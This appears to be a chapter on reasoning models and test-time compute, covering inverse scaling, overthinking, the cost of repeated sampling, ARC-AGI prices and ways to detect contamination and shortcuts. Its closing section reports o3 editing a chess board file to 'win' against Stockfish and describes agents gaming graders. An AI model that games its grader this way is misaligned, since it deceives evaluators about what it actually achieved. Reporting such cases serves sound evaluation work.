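In most of the experiments so far, extra reasoning raised accuracy or left it about the same. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which extra reasoning lowers accuracy, a pattern they call inverse scaling. They tested nine reasoning models from 2025 on counting questions, grade predictions and logic puzzles.

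### Counting two games

In one of the counting questions, you have a board game and a video game, and the task is to work out how many games you have. The text in between gives a 13% chance that the games are imported and a 61% chance that they came from certain friends. It also states that you are very unlikely to have more than 38 games and that the number is probably divisible by 2.

The expected answer is 2, which Claude Opus 4 gave with its extended reasoning turned off. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it answered 26. It had arrived at 2 more than once along the way, but it kept returning to the percentages because they seemed too precise to be irrelevant. Eventually it multiplied 13 by 2 and noted that 26 is even and below 38. (You could object that owning two games doesn't rule out owning others, but nothing in the question supports 26.)

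Gema and colleagues generated 2,500 questions like this one, and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code as the distraction. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% on the first set, and to about 80% on the second. Distractions about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered accuracy by at most about two points.

Some questions imitated famous puzzles. One gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer was 1, but models often recognized the birthday paradox and applied its mathematics. o3 did better when the question contained more distractions, probably because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognize.

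One proposed mechanism is that irrelevant text draws the model's attention. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that models gave disproportionate attention to distracting text, especially when they answered wrongly. This is consistent with the drop in accuracy when a prompt contains several problems, but neither finding proves that attention caused the errors.

### Losing a good first guess

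In the second task, models predicted students' grades on a scale from 0 to 10, using real survey data on how the students spent their time. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. One student, whose actual grade was 7.3, studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and exercised for 9. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without extended reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. As its reasoning got longer, it put more weight on how tired the student must be.

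With larger budgets, Opus 4's predictions across the whole set also depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Its arguments were plausible, but it had no data to test them against. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, longer reasoning hurt only o3-mini.

### Assigned length and chosen length

The third task was a set of 200 logic puzzles. Each describes five to eight people in a row and gives clues such as "the squash player is immediately to the left of the person who likes fishing".

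Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. First, they gave the model a token budget and told it to use the whole budget. (For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high effort settings.) Second, they left length out of the prompt, sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank.

| Task | As the assigned budget grew | From shortest to longest chosen answers |
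|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractions | All three Claude models declined; o3 and o3-mini stayed near 100%; two open-weight models improved | Claude models, o4-mini and all three open-weight models declined |
| Counting, code distractions | Claude models declined; OpenAI's models improved | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 declined; most others changed little |
| Grades, no examples | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 declined; Qwen3-32B improved | Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini declined; others had no clear trend |
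| Logic puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini improved overall; others had no clear trend | All nine models declined |

The logic puzzles show why the two methods can disagree. Comparing answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as the reason some answers are longer. But a model that makes an early mistake in one run may write a lot while trying to recover and still get the answer wrong.

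Suppose a model gets stuck on 20% of its runs. Stuck runs are always longer than the others, and they reach the right answer 30% of the time, compared with 95% for the rest. Among five runs, the longest is a stuck one 67% of the time, so the longest answer is right only about 51% of the time, while the shortest is right about 95% of the time. Accuracy falls steeply with length here, even if the extra reasoning is why 30% of the stuck runs reach the right answer.

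Assigned budgets avoid this problem because researchers set them before the run begins. On the logic puzzles, asking for more reasoning mostly helped or made no clear difference, so when models chose their own reasoning length, the lower accuracy of longer answers probably came from runs that got stuck. Gema and colleagues suggest instead that models allocate their reasoning less well when nobody sets a budget. But they also observed that the longest answers often contained attempts to resolve contradictions, as you would expect from runs that had gone wrong.

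DeepSeek-R1's most striking result has the same weakness. With five mathematical distractions, the model's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but there was no such pattern when it was assigned reasoning budgets. The Claude models' decline on the counting tasks is better evidence that longer reasoning can cause errors, because it mostly appeared with both methods.

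An assigned budget may do more than lengthen the reasoning, because a model told to spend thousands of tokens on a trivial question could reasonably treat the question as harder than it is. Gema and colleagues therefore ran another version of the experiment in which they told models that they didn't need to use the whole budget. The Claude models' accuracy still fell on questions with mathematical distractions, although Opus 4's fell less on those with code. The instruction to spend a given number of tokens may have contributed to the errors, but it can't explain all of them.

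### No decline on ordinary arithmetic

Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no such decline on four standard sets of grade-school arithmetic problems, including GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences. However, the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning on these problems even with large budgets, so the results don't show what would happen with much longer reasoning. The irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC also state simple facts, while the distractions in the counting task look like parts of a harder problem.

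Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to find cases where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. Their results show that such cases exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

### Abandoning a right answer

Repeated self-revision is another proposed mechanism. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, studied it by cutting a model's reasoning off at each line break and making the model answer from what it had written so far. They mostly used open-weight models and questions about images. Models would have answered correctly at some point but ended with a wrong answer on about 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form questions. Most of these changes from right to wrong came from faulty logic or misreading the image, and few came from calculation errors.

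Stopping each run the first time its answer was right would have raised accuracy by almost ten points on average, but this requires the answer key. The measure also has the same flaw as pass@k. If a model switches between two answers, the right one will probably appear at one of the many cutoff points, even if its reasoning never gave good grounds for choosing it.

The reasoning also gained more right answers than it lost. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, a model called MM-Eureka scored 38.6% when it answered immediately and 48.2% after reasoning in full, even though it abandoned a right answer on 11.3% of the problems.

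*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) estimates that six models finished 5.6 to 13.4 points below the highest accuracy they reached during their reasoning. Some of that loss is a statistical artifact, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Most of the later reasoning steps did not measurably change accuracy.

### Questions with a missing premise

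Longer reasoning can also fail to help when the right response is that a question has no answer. If someone asked how many three-digit numbers have digits adding up to a certain total, but left out the total, no amount of reasoning would produce the number. (Problems with contradictory premises are a related test.)

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) made 582 unanswerable questions by deleting a necessary number from grade-school word problems. They measured how much each model wrote and how often it pointed out the missing number instead of answering.

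| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, missing premise | Pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The three reasoning models, at the bottom of the table, wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing. R1 expressed doubt that the question was solvable in 95.5% of its responses, on average by the second step. It then went back over the question, suggested what the user might have meant, questioned those suggestions, and in most cases gave an answer anyway.

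Reasoning models don't all behave this way. Although o1 also wrote more, it pointed out the missing premise slightly more often than any other model in the table. Training seems to matter more than length. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50 of R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, the model wrote longer answers and pointed out missing premises less often. They suspect that reinforcement learning doesn't limit length enough. Another likely cause is that a model never earns a reward for saying a problem has no answer if every training problem has one.

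### Newer models

Longer reasoning still lowers the scores of some newer models on some tasks. No one appears to have published a rerun of Gema and colleagues' tasks on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those particular failures remain.

Lee and colleagues ran the closest replication, adding distracting material to 11 existing benchmarks. Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, but the comparison didn't fix the length of reasoning, so models getting stuck could explain both the longer reasoning and the lower accuracy. Another limitation is that the strongest model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025.

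In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) randomly assigned the length of reasoning, from no written reasoning to about 15 steps or no limit. Across seven models, longer reasoning lowered scores by an estimated 17 points (95% credible interval 8 to 26) on questions with deep uncertainty, such as ethical dilemmas and forecasts of one-off events. There was no such drop on questions with definite answers. The two frontier models showed the same pattern, but their results weren't conclusive. Correct answers are also harder to define for dilemmas than for counting questions.

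More recent evidence comes from effort settings. In *CaveBench*, Gemini's score fell from 31 of the 200 questions to 16 at high effort, which is probably more than chance. Sol improved overall, but while its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums, it fell from 70% to 50% on patterns of stress in a transparent material. There were only ten questions of each type, so that fall is a difference of two questions. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* reports that, across more than 150 web research tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored lower at high effort than at low.

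Small reversals can easily be luck. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* ran GPT-5.6 Sol once per effort setting on each of 89 terminal tasks. At extra-high effort, the model solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved. When the study repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce.

Whether reasoning hurts can also depend on model size. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on text containing stray instructions they were supposed to ignore. Turning reasoning on made models with up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this but partly helped larger ones.

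### Keeping long reasoning stable

The simplest way to force longer reasoning, called budget forcing, is to insert the word "Wait" when the model tries to stop. This often helps for a few rounds, but then the model starts to repeat itself and loses accuracy. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by limiting how much of its earlier reasoning the model can see.

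Their method, Min-Seek, keeps the question, the model's first attempt and the shortest reconsideration so far in context. Suppose the first four reconsiderations are 400, 300, 400 and 250 tokens long. The model has the first in context while writing the second, the second while writing the third and fourth, and the fourth while writing the fifth. The idea is that models write more when trying to recover from a mistake, so shorter reconsiderations are more likely to be sound. Discarded reasoning can still have an influence, because a later reconsideration may build on it.

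Metel and colleagues tested two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, budget forcing worked best with at most two extra rounds, which raised accuracy by an average of 6.9% relative to normal reasoning. With Min-Seek, the gain settled at about 13.7% and held even when 100 or more rounds were allowed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain from budget forcing peaked at 9.0%, while the gain from Min-Seek settled at 9.5% or more.

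These are relative gains from one run per question, and the researchers used a slightly different version of Min-Seek for each model. They also didn't test it on problems with distractions. It might have helped with the two games, where the short, direct thought was correct. But when the obvious answer is wrong, as 55 is in the digit problem, keeping the shortest thought could preserve the mistake.

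Another option is to spend the same compute on several independent attempts and take the most common answer. Ghosal et al. (2025), in *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, report that this gave up to 20% higher accuracy than extending one chain. An error in one attempt can't spread to the others, but voting can still widen the robustness gap if a distraction makes a wrong answer the most common one.

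Training can also make models less vulnerable to distractions. Lee and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on problems containing distracting material, and added a reward for identifying the useful information. When the distractions were written to resemble the question, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 31.5, so most of the gain came from training on problems with distractions.

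## How the cost grows

If a shift makes problems harder for a system but not impossible, more compute can make up the difference, at a price. For repeated sampling, the price follows from the success rate. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and a perfect verifier recognizes a right answer when one appears. To have at least a 95% chance of success, the system needs k attempts, where

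1 − (1 − p)^k ≥ 0.95, so k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | Average attempts until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 29 | 10 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |

A shift that lowers the success rate from 30% to 1% therefore has a compute multiplier of about 33. At ten cents an attempt, the cost of one problem rises from 90 cents to $29.90. Stopping at the first success lowers both costs, but the second is still about 30 times the first. An imperfect verifier would add to the cost.

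Each attempt may also get longer. In ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.8 at low effort cost $0.67 per task on version 1 of the ARC-AGI puzzles and $1.68 on version 2, or 2.5 times as much, while its accuracy fell from 88% to 62%. If attempts at the 1% problem were also 2.5 times as expensive, the multiplier would be 83 instead of 33.

### Why the average success rate misleads

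Putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula can overstate how many problems repeated attempts will solve. For an average of 30%, the formula gives about 96% of problems solved after nine attempts. But suppose the model's success rate per attempt is 59% on half the problems and 1% on the other half. The average is still 30%, yet nine attempts solve nearly all of the first half and only 9% of the second, or 54% overall.

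Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, point out that the shortcut always errs in this direction. Extra attempts are mostly wasted on problems the model would have solved anyway, so a spread of success rates lowers the benefit. They model the spread explicitly and find that, for a fixed compute budget, it is better to train a smaller model for longer, because each attempt uses less compute and the budget allows more of them. They tested models with under a billion parameters on eight simple tasks. On shifted problems, a small model's success rate could drop so far that the additional attempts would not make up for it.

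The spread also explains a pattern that puzzled researchers. In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and found that its negative logarithm falls as a power law, a·k^(−b). When coverage is high, its negative logarithm is close to the share of problems still unsolved, so each halving of that share requires multiplying the number of attempts by the same factor.

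For a single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks much faster. If p is 10%, every ten extra attempts cut it to about a third of its previous value. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using Brown and colleagues' data from Pythia, an older family of models, on 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, even though the average followed a power law.

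This happens because the easy problems are solved first. After 1,000 attempts, almost every unsolved problem has a success rate well below 1% per attempt, so further progress depends on how many such problems the set contains. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of problems with success rate p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, the share still unsolved after k attempts eventually falls like k^(−b). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds.

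One exception fits the theory. In experiments on getting models to comply with harmful requests, a small Llama model complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts. No group of requests was nearly impossible for it, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

### How a shift flattens the curve

Suppose the success rates on an original set are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which gives b = 1. A shift then pushes many problems close to zero, so that b = 0.3. These numbers are invented, but the shares follow from the formula:

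| Attempts per problem | Originals unsolved | Shifted problems unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 44.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 11.3% |

Making ten times as many attempts cuts the number of unsolved original problems to about a tenth, but only halves the number of unsolved shifted problems. The compute multiplier, which is the ratio of attempts needed on the shifted set to attempts needed on the originals, therefore grows with the target accuracy. Solving half the problems takes one attempt per problem on the originals and seven on the shifted set. Solving 90% takes nine and about 1,500, and solving 99% takes 99 and about 3.2 million. The multiplier rises from 7 to roughly 33,000, so a study that measured it only at 50% accuracy would badly underestimate the compute needed for reliable performance.

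A shift flattens the curve when it lowers success rates much more on some problems than on others, leaving some near zero. Collecting a model's failures into a test set is likely to produce this pattern. If a shift instead halved every success rate, b would stay at 1 and the multiplier would be about 2 for any high target.

A problem that a model can never solve is hard to tell from one that takes many attempts. After 299 failures in a row, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, but it could still be 0.1%.

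Schaeffer and colleagues forecast the curve by fitting a distribution to the measured success rates and extrapolating. On synthetic data, this was as accurate as the usual method and used 100 to 10,000 times less compute. It could help estimate in advance how much compute a shift would take, but the forecast relies on an assumption about problems the model has never solved.

### What log-linear returns cost

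Reports often describe the gains of reasoning models as log-linear, meaning that each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, accuracy rises by the same number of percentage points. If accuracy rises by s points for every tenfold increase, closing a gap of G points takes 10^(G/s) times as much compute.

Suppose s is 10 and spending $1 per problem gives 60% accuracy. Then $10 gives 70%, $100 gives 80% and $1,000 gives 90%. The first ten-point gain costs an extra $9, the next $90 and the third $900. Closing a robustness gap of ten points would multiply the cost by ten, and closing a gap of 20 points would multiply it by 100. On a graph with a logarithmic cost axis, these increases look like equal steps along a straight line.

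OpenAI's o3 preview gives a real example. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results on 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks at two budgets:

| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

According to ARC Prize, the larger budget used about 172 times as much compute as the smaller one, a more precise figure than the factor of 100 given earlier. Each sample used about 56,000 tokens at both budgets, so the larger budget paid for more attempts, not longer ones. The gain was about 5.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, or $38,000 for each additional task solved. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. Even at the larger budget, the system failed about 9% of the tasks in a separate public set, although people find them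 straightforward, so its success rate on some of them was probably very close to zero.

The dollar figures are less certain than the token counts. Because o3 preview never had a public price, ARC Prize used the prices of related models, and estimates for the same amount of computation have varied. Its mid-2025 comparison, *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, lists the smaller budget at $200 per task instead of $26. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* puts the larger budget at more than six times the current figure.

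### When more reasoning costs less

GPT-6 Astra shows the opposite pattern on ARC-AGI-3, the version made of small games. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model saves, the most expensive settings were among the worst:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
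| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

Raising Astra's effort from medium to maximum cut the cost by 46% and raised the score by 24 points, because Astra needed fewer actions. Every action requires another call to the model, so if the model generates twice as much reasoning before each action but needs a third as many actions, it generates less in total.

A shorter game also reduces the number of tokens the model must process. If each move adds 500 tokens to a history that the model processes again at every call, a 100-move game requires processing about 2.5 million tokens, while a 50-move game requires only about 0.64 million. Trimming or summarizing the history makes the difference smaller.

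An agent that fails to work out a game can cost the most to run, because it keeps making moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that ARC Prize planned to cap agents at five times the human number of attempts for this reason. An agent that works out the game can finish far below the cap. According to Buntz, Astra averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline at maximum effort with the harness that preserves its reasoning. That harness also cost less at every setting from medium up, between $17,332 and $19,285.

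The o3 preview couldn't save money this way. Its samples were separate attempts at the same task, so insight gained in one didn't shorten the next. Astra's moves depended on one another, so better thinking early in a game made later calls unnecessary. Total cost in long agent tasks therefore partly reflects how well the run went. If you plotted Astra's scores against dollars, more compute would seem to make it worse from medium effort upward, even though its score rose with each increase in reasoning effort.

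### Bills that are hard to predict

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen et al., 2025), a Microsoft study of nine models and eight benchmarks, found that token use was a poor guide to accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens. Token use could also vary widely when the same model answered the same question repeatedly, even if every answer was correct. Actual costs could therefore differ greatly from a budget based on average token use.

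Models didn't always use more tokens on harder problems. On calendar planning, token use kept rising as the constraints got tighter, and accuracy held up fairly well. On the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, token use leveled off around the sixth of eight difficulty levels while accuracy kept falling.

Balachandran and colleagues then gave GPT-4o up to 256 attempts at the traveling salesman problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. Accuracy rose from 42% to 95% on an easy set but did not rise significantly on a hard set. On the AIME problems, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of calls. The returns for the same model therefore depended on the problems. These models are all old now, but you would expect a flat curve from any model whose success rates on a set are close to zero.

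### Falling prices

The price of a given score has fallen quickly. The o3 preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $4,560 per task. In 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% at low effort for $0.67 per task, about 6,800 times less. Raising its effort still brought diminishing returns. Moving from low to medium added 3.5 points for 24 cents more per task, while moving from high to maximum added half a point for $1.29 more.

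Models with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in cost. The Decoder reports that o4-mini scored about 21% at five cents per task, while the older o1-pro cost roughly $11 per task for a similar result.

How steep the decline in cost looks depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. In ARC Prize's mid-2025 comparison, Claude Opus 4 scored 35.7% for $1.25 per task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.3% for under four cents. A 2026 newsletter, *Reasoning for a tenth of a cent*, gives figures that put GPT-5.6 Luna at 34.2% for about 0.8 cents, which is around 1/160 of Opus 4's cost but only a fifth of Gemini's. OpenAI had just cut its prices by 80%, and before the cut Luna would have cost about as much as the cheapest comparable model a year earlier. The fivefold decline may therefore owe little to more efficient reasoning.

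Small systems built for the puzzles are cheaper still:

- BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million parameters, scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.0007 per task, according to the same newsletter. Its maker's page, Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ*, describes it as specialized for this kind of visual reasoning.
- Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, present AlexNot, which searches for short programs and has no neural network. It scored 13.33% on version 2's public tasks for $0.000035 each.
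- mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small transformer that reached 44% on version 1's public tasks. The 67 cents paid for the whole run, including training from scratch.

mvakde argues against comparing such systems with commercial models by cost per task. A commercial model's figure leaves out the enormous cost of training it, while the 67 cents leaves out nothing. On the other hand, the small transformer learned from the example pairs of all the test tasks together, so dividing its bill by the number of tasks isn't realistic for someone who has just one puzzle to solve. When it trained on each task separately, its accuracy dropped to 20%. ARC Prize reports the same score for CompressARC, which also learns each puzzle from scratch and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

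Learning during the test can raise a model's score far above what its first answers achieve. *arc tiny transformer models* describes a 50-million-parameter model that solved 9% of version 1's public tasks when it wrote its most probable output. After retraining on the test tasks' examples and pooling 128 candidate answers, it solved 47.75%. Combining three separately retrained copies tripled the compute but raised the score only to 51.5%, a gain of less than four points.

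Low prices on a familiar format are a poor guide to the cost of handling a new one. mvakde's transformer scored 44% on version 1 of ARC-AGI but 7% on version 2, and a system specialized for version 1 might not be able to play an ARC-AGI-3 game at all. Developers spent money on training and design for each format, and a new format can require them to do so again. After that, solving tasks can become much cheaper, as the low-budget winners of the 2026 competition showed on version 2.

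### Worst-case limits

Complexity theory studies how fast computing time must grow for the hardest problems of each size, whatever method the solver uses. A standard example is 3-SAT, the menu puzzle in which each guest has three wishes. With n dishes there are 2ⁿ menus, so each added dish doubles the time needed to check them all.

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that no method can avoid this kind of growth. It states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). If c were 0.1, every ten extra dishes would double the work.

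In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved ETH false with algorithms that their AI models had found. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Leaving aside a factor that grows only polynomially, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

As n grows, the ratio of the exponent to n approaches zero, which ETH ruled out. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since posted an 18-page elementary proof.

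However, "eventually" here means at very large n. The O omits a constant, but if that constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent for a million dishes is about 0.97n, compared with n for checking every menu. It doesn't fall to half of n until n has 78 digits. A reasoning model that used this algorithm on a ten-dish puzzle would gain nothing over checking all 1,024 menus. Conventional solvers are also much faster than exhaustive checking on most practical problems, and the refutation doesn't change how they perform.

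Fortnow notes that the result doesn't improve on the best algorithm for the traveling salesman problem, which still takes about 2ⁿ steps for n cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the result no longer helps. Many theorems that used ETH to show that other problems are hard have also lost their support, but those problems may still be hard.

Whether P equals NP remains open. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Most theorists believe the two differ. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the same blog, gives two reasons for this belief but acknowledges that neither is a proof. The first is that many people have tried and failed to solve problems like 3-SAT quickly. The second, which the post calls more compelling, is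 that a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for everything in NP.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can solve only problems in P. If P and NP differ, no such model can solve every 3-SAT puzzle correctly, however well its developers train it. The hardest puzzles would then need a number of tokens that grows faster than any polynomial in the puzzle's size. Letting the model write and run programs wouldn't remove this limit, because it applies to the programs too.

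But this limit explains almost none of the failures on shifted benchmarks. It applies to whole families of problems as they grow without bound, not to a particular puzzle with ten variables or a fixed set of 120 tasks. Rewording a problem doesn't change its complexity. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for every move, so P versus NP doesn't explain why a model fails at eight disks. Problems that are hard in the worst case may also be easy in typical cases, and a user may accept a good route that isn't provably the shortest.

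The refutation of ETH shows that compute can also be used to find a better algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core method using 14 million output tokens, without human input. The o3 preview used about 57 million tokens per ARC-AGI-1 task at its larger budget. The two models' tokens aren't equally expensive, and the 14 million doesn't include the compute used to train the model. Still, unlike extra samples, which help only with the current instance, a new algorithm works on every later instance of the problem.

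## Telling robust competence from its appearance

A model that answers 54 to the digit problem may have used a method that would also work for six-digit numbers or a different total. It may instead have seen the problem in training (contamination), used a formula that happens to fit this case (a shortcut), had a lucky run, or found the answer in a file left readable during the test (gaming the grader). Each of these four causes needs its own test, because a fresh problem rules out a memorized answer but not a lucky guess, and repeating the run rules out only the lucky guess.

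### Contamination

One test for contamination is to give a model the start of a problem and have it continue. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. A related Qwen model was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" for one problem. It added the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7.

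Given part of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newly released set, and correctly answered 2%. It completed 20% of the 2024 AIME problems but none from 2025. Some endings are easy to guess, so Llama's results are a useful comparison. When the models saw 80% of the text, Qwen completed 17% of the 2025 problems and Llama completed 10%.

The test detects only text that a model can recite. A model trained on paraphrases of the problems, or on the answers alone, could pass it.

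This contamination had already misled researchers. Earlier in 2025, several teams reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's mathematics even with random rewards, which carry no information about the right answer. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on MATH-500, where even rewarding a popular wrong answer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama gained little or got worse. They then generated arithmetic problems from random numbers that the model couldn't have seen before. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made it worse.

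They argue that training with random rewards made Qwen more likely to recall memorized answers. Random arithmetic differs from competition problems in other ways, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a marginal gain on LiveMathBench as well, but the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. It attributes that gain to better-organized answers, not recall. It also found the same signs of contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the general point that a model can get better at returning an answer without getting better at solving new problems.

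Contamination can also make extra compute seem to close a robustness gap. Suppose a model has memorized half the original problems and solves the rest by reasoning, with 40% accuracy at a small budget and 80% at a large one. Its score on the originals rises from 70% to 90%. It can't recall answers to the shifted versions, so its score on those rises from 40% to 80%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 10, although the model reasons equally well about both sets at each budget.

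Fresh contest problems avoid most of this, but one year's contest may be harder than another's. A model whose training ended before both contests provides a control, because any difference in its scores must come from difficulty or chance. Chance is a serious concern when each contest has only 30 problems. A fall from 90% to 80% is a difference of three problems, with a standard error of about nine percentage points.

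Even when a problem is new, an agent can find its solution online during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination. A larger compute budget could make it more likely, because the agent has more time to search. NIST uses a tool to read transcripts and flag possible cases, and humans check each one.

### Shortcuts

To detect a shortcut, researchers compare a model's answers to a problem and its variants, as in the perturbation studies described earlier. A drop in accuracy is stronger evidence of a shortcut if the wrong answers are the ones the shortcut would give. For example, when the digit problem's total changes from 10 to 11, a cluster of wrong answers at 65 would suggest that the model is still subtracting one, while wrong answers scattered between 50 and 70 would suggest ordinary slips.

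Pairing also helps to separate a real drop from chance. Suppose a model attempts 200 pairs, solving only the original in 20 of them and only the variant in eight. In the other 172 pairs it solves both versions or neither, so those pairs don't show which version is harder for it. If the two versions were equally hard, the model would be equally likely to solve either one in each of the 28 pairs where it solves only one, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 4% of the time. The six-point drop is therefore fairly good evidence of a real difference, though it doesn't show whether the variant exposes a shortcut or is just harder.

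### Luck across attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds on all k attempts with probability pᵏ. For p = 90% and k = 8, that is 43%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one of eight right | All eight right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 5.8% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 43% |
| 95% | nearly 100% | 66% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 92% |

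A developer who reports pass@8 could describe the first four models in the table as almost perfect. The all-attempts score separates them, and it shows gains that are hard to see in other scores near their ceilings. If longer reasoning raises a model's per-attempt success rate from 90% to 95%, its all-attempts score for eight attempts rises by 23 points. A score of 90% requires a per-attempt success rate of about 98.7%.

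Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives an estimate that is too high on average. A better method uses n runs, of which c were right, and calculates the chance that k of those runs chosen at random were all right:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With 14 right answers in 16 runs, this gives 23% for eight attempts. The simpler calculation, (14/16)⁸, gives 34%.

For a system that votes among several samples, one attempt should mean one complete vote. If a model is right 60% of the time on a problem with two possible answers, eight single attempts will all be right only 2% of the time. Eight separate votes, each among 25 samples, will all be right about 26% of the time. Voting therefore improves reliability, but it uses 25 times the compute and depends on the right answer being the most common one.

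### Gaming the grader

An agent can satisfy a grader without doing the task. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a Palisade Research experiment in which models had to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than they were. OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won a normal game. A test that recorded only wins would have rated it an excellent chess player.

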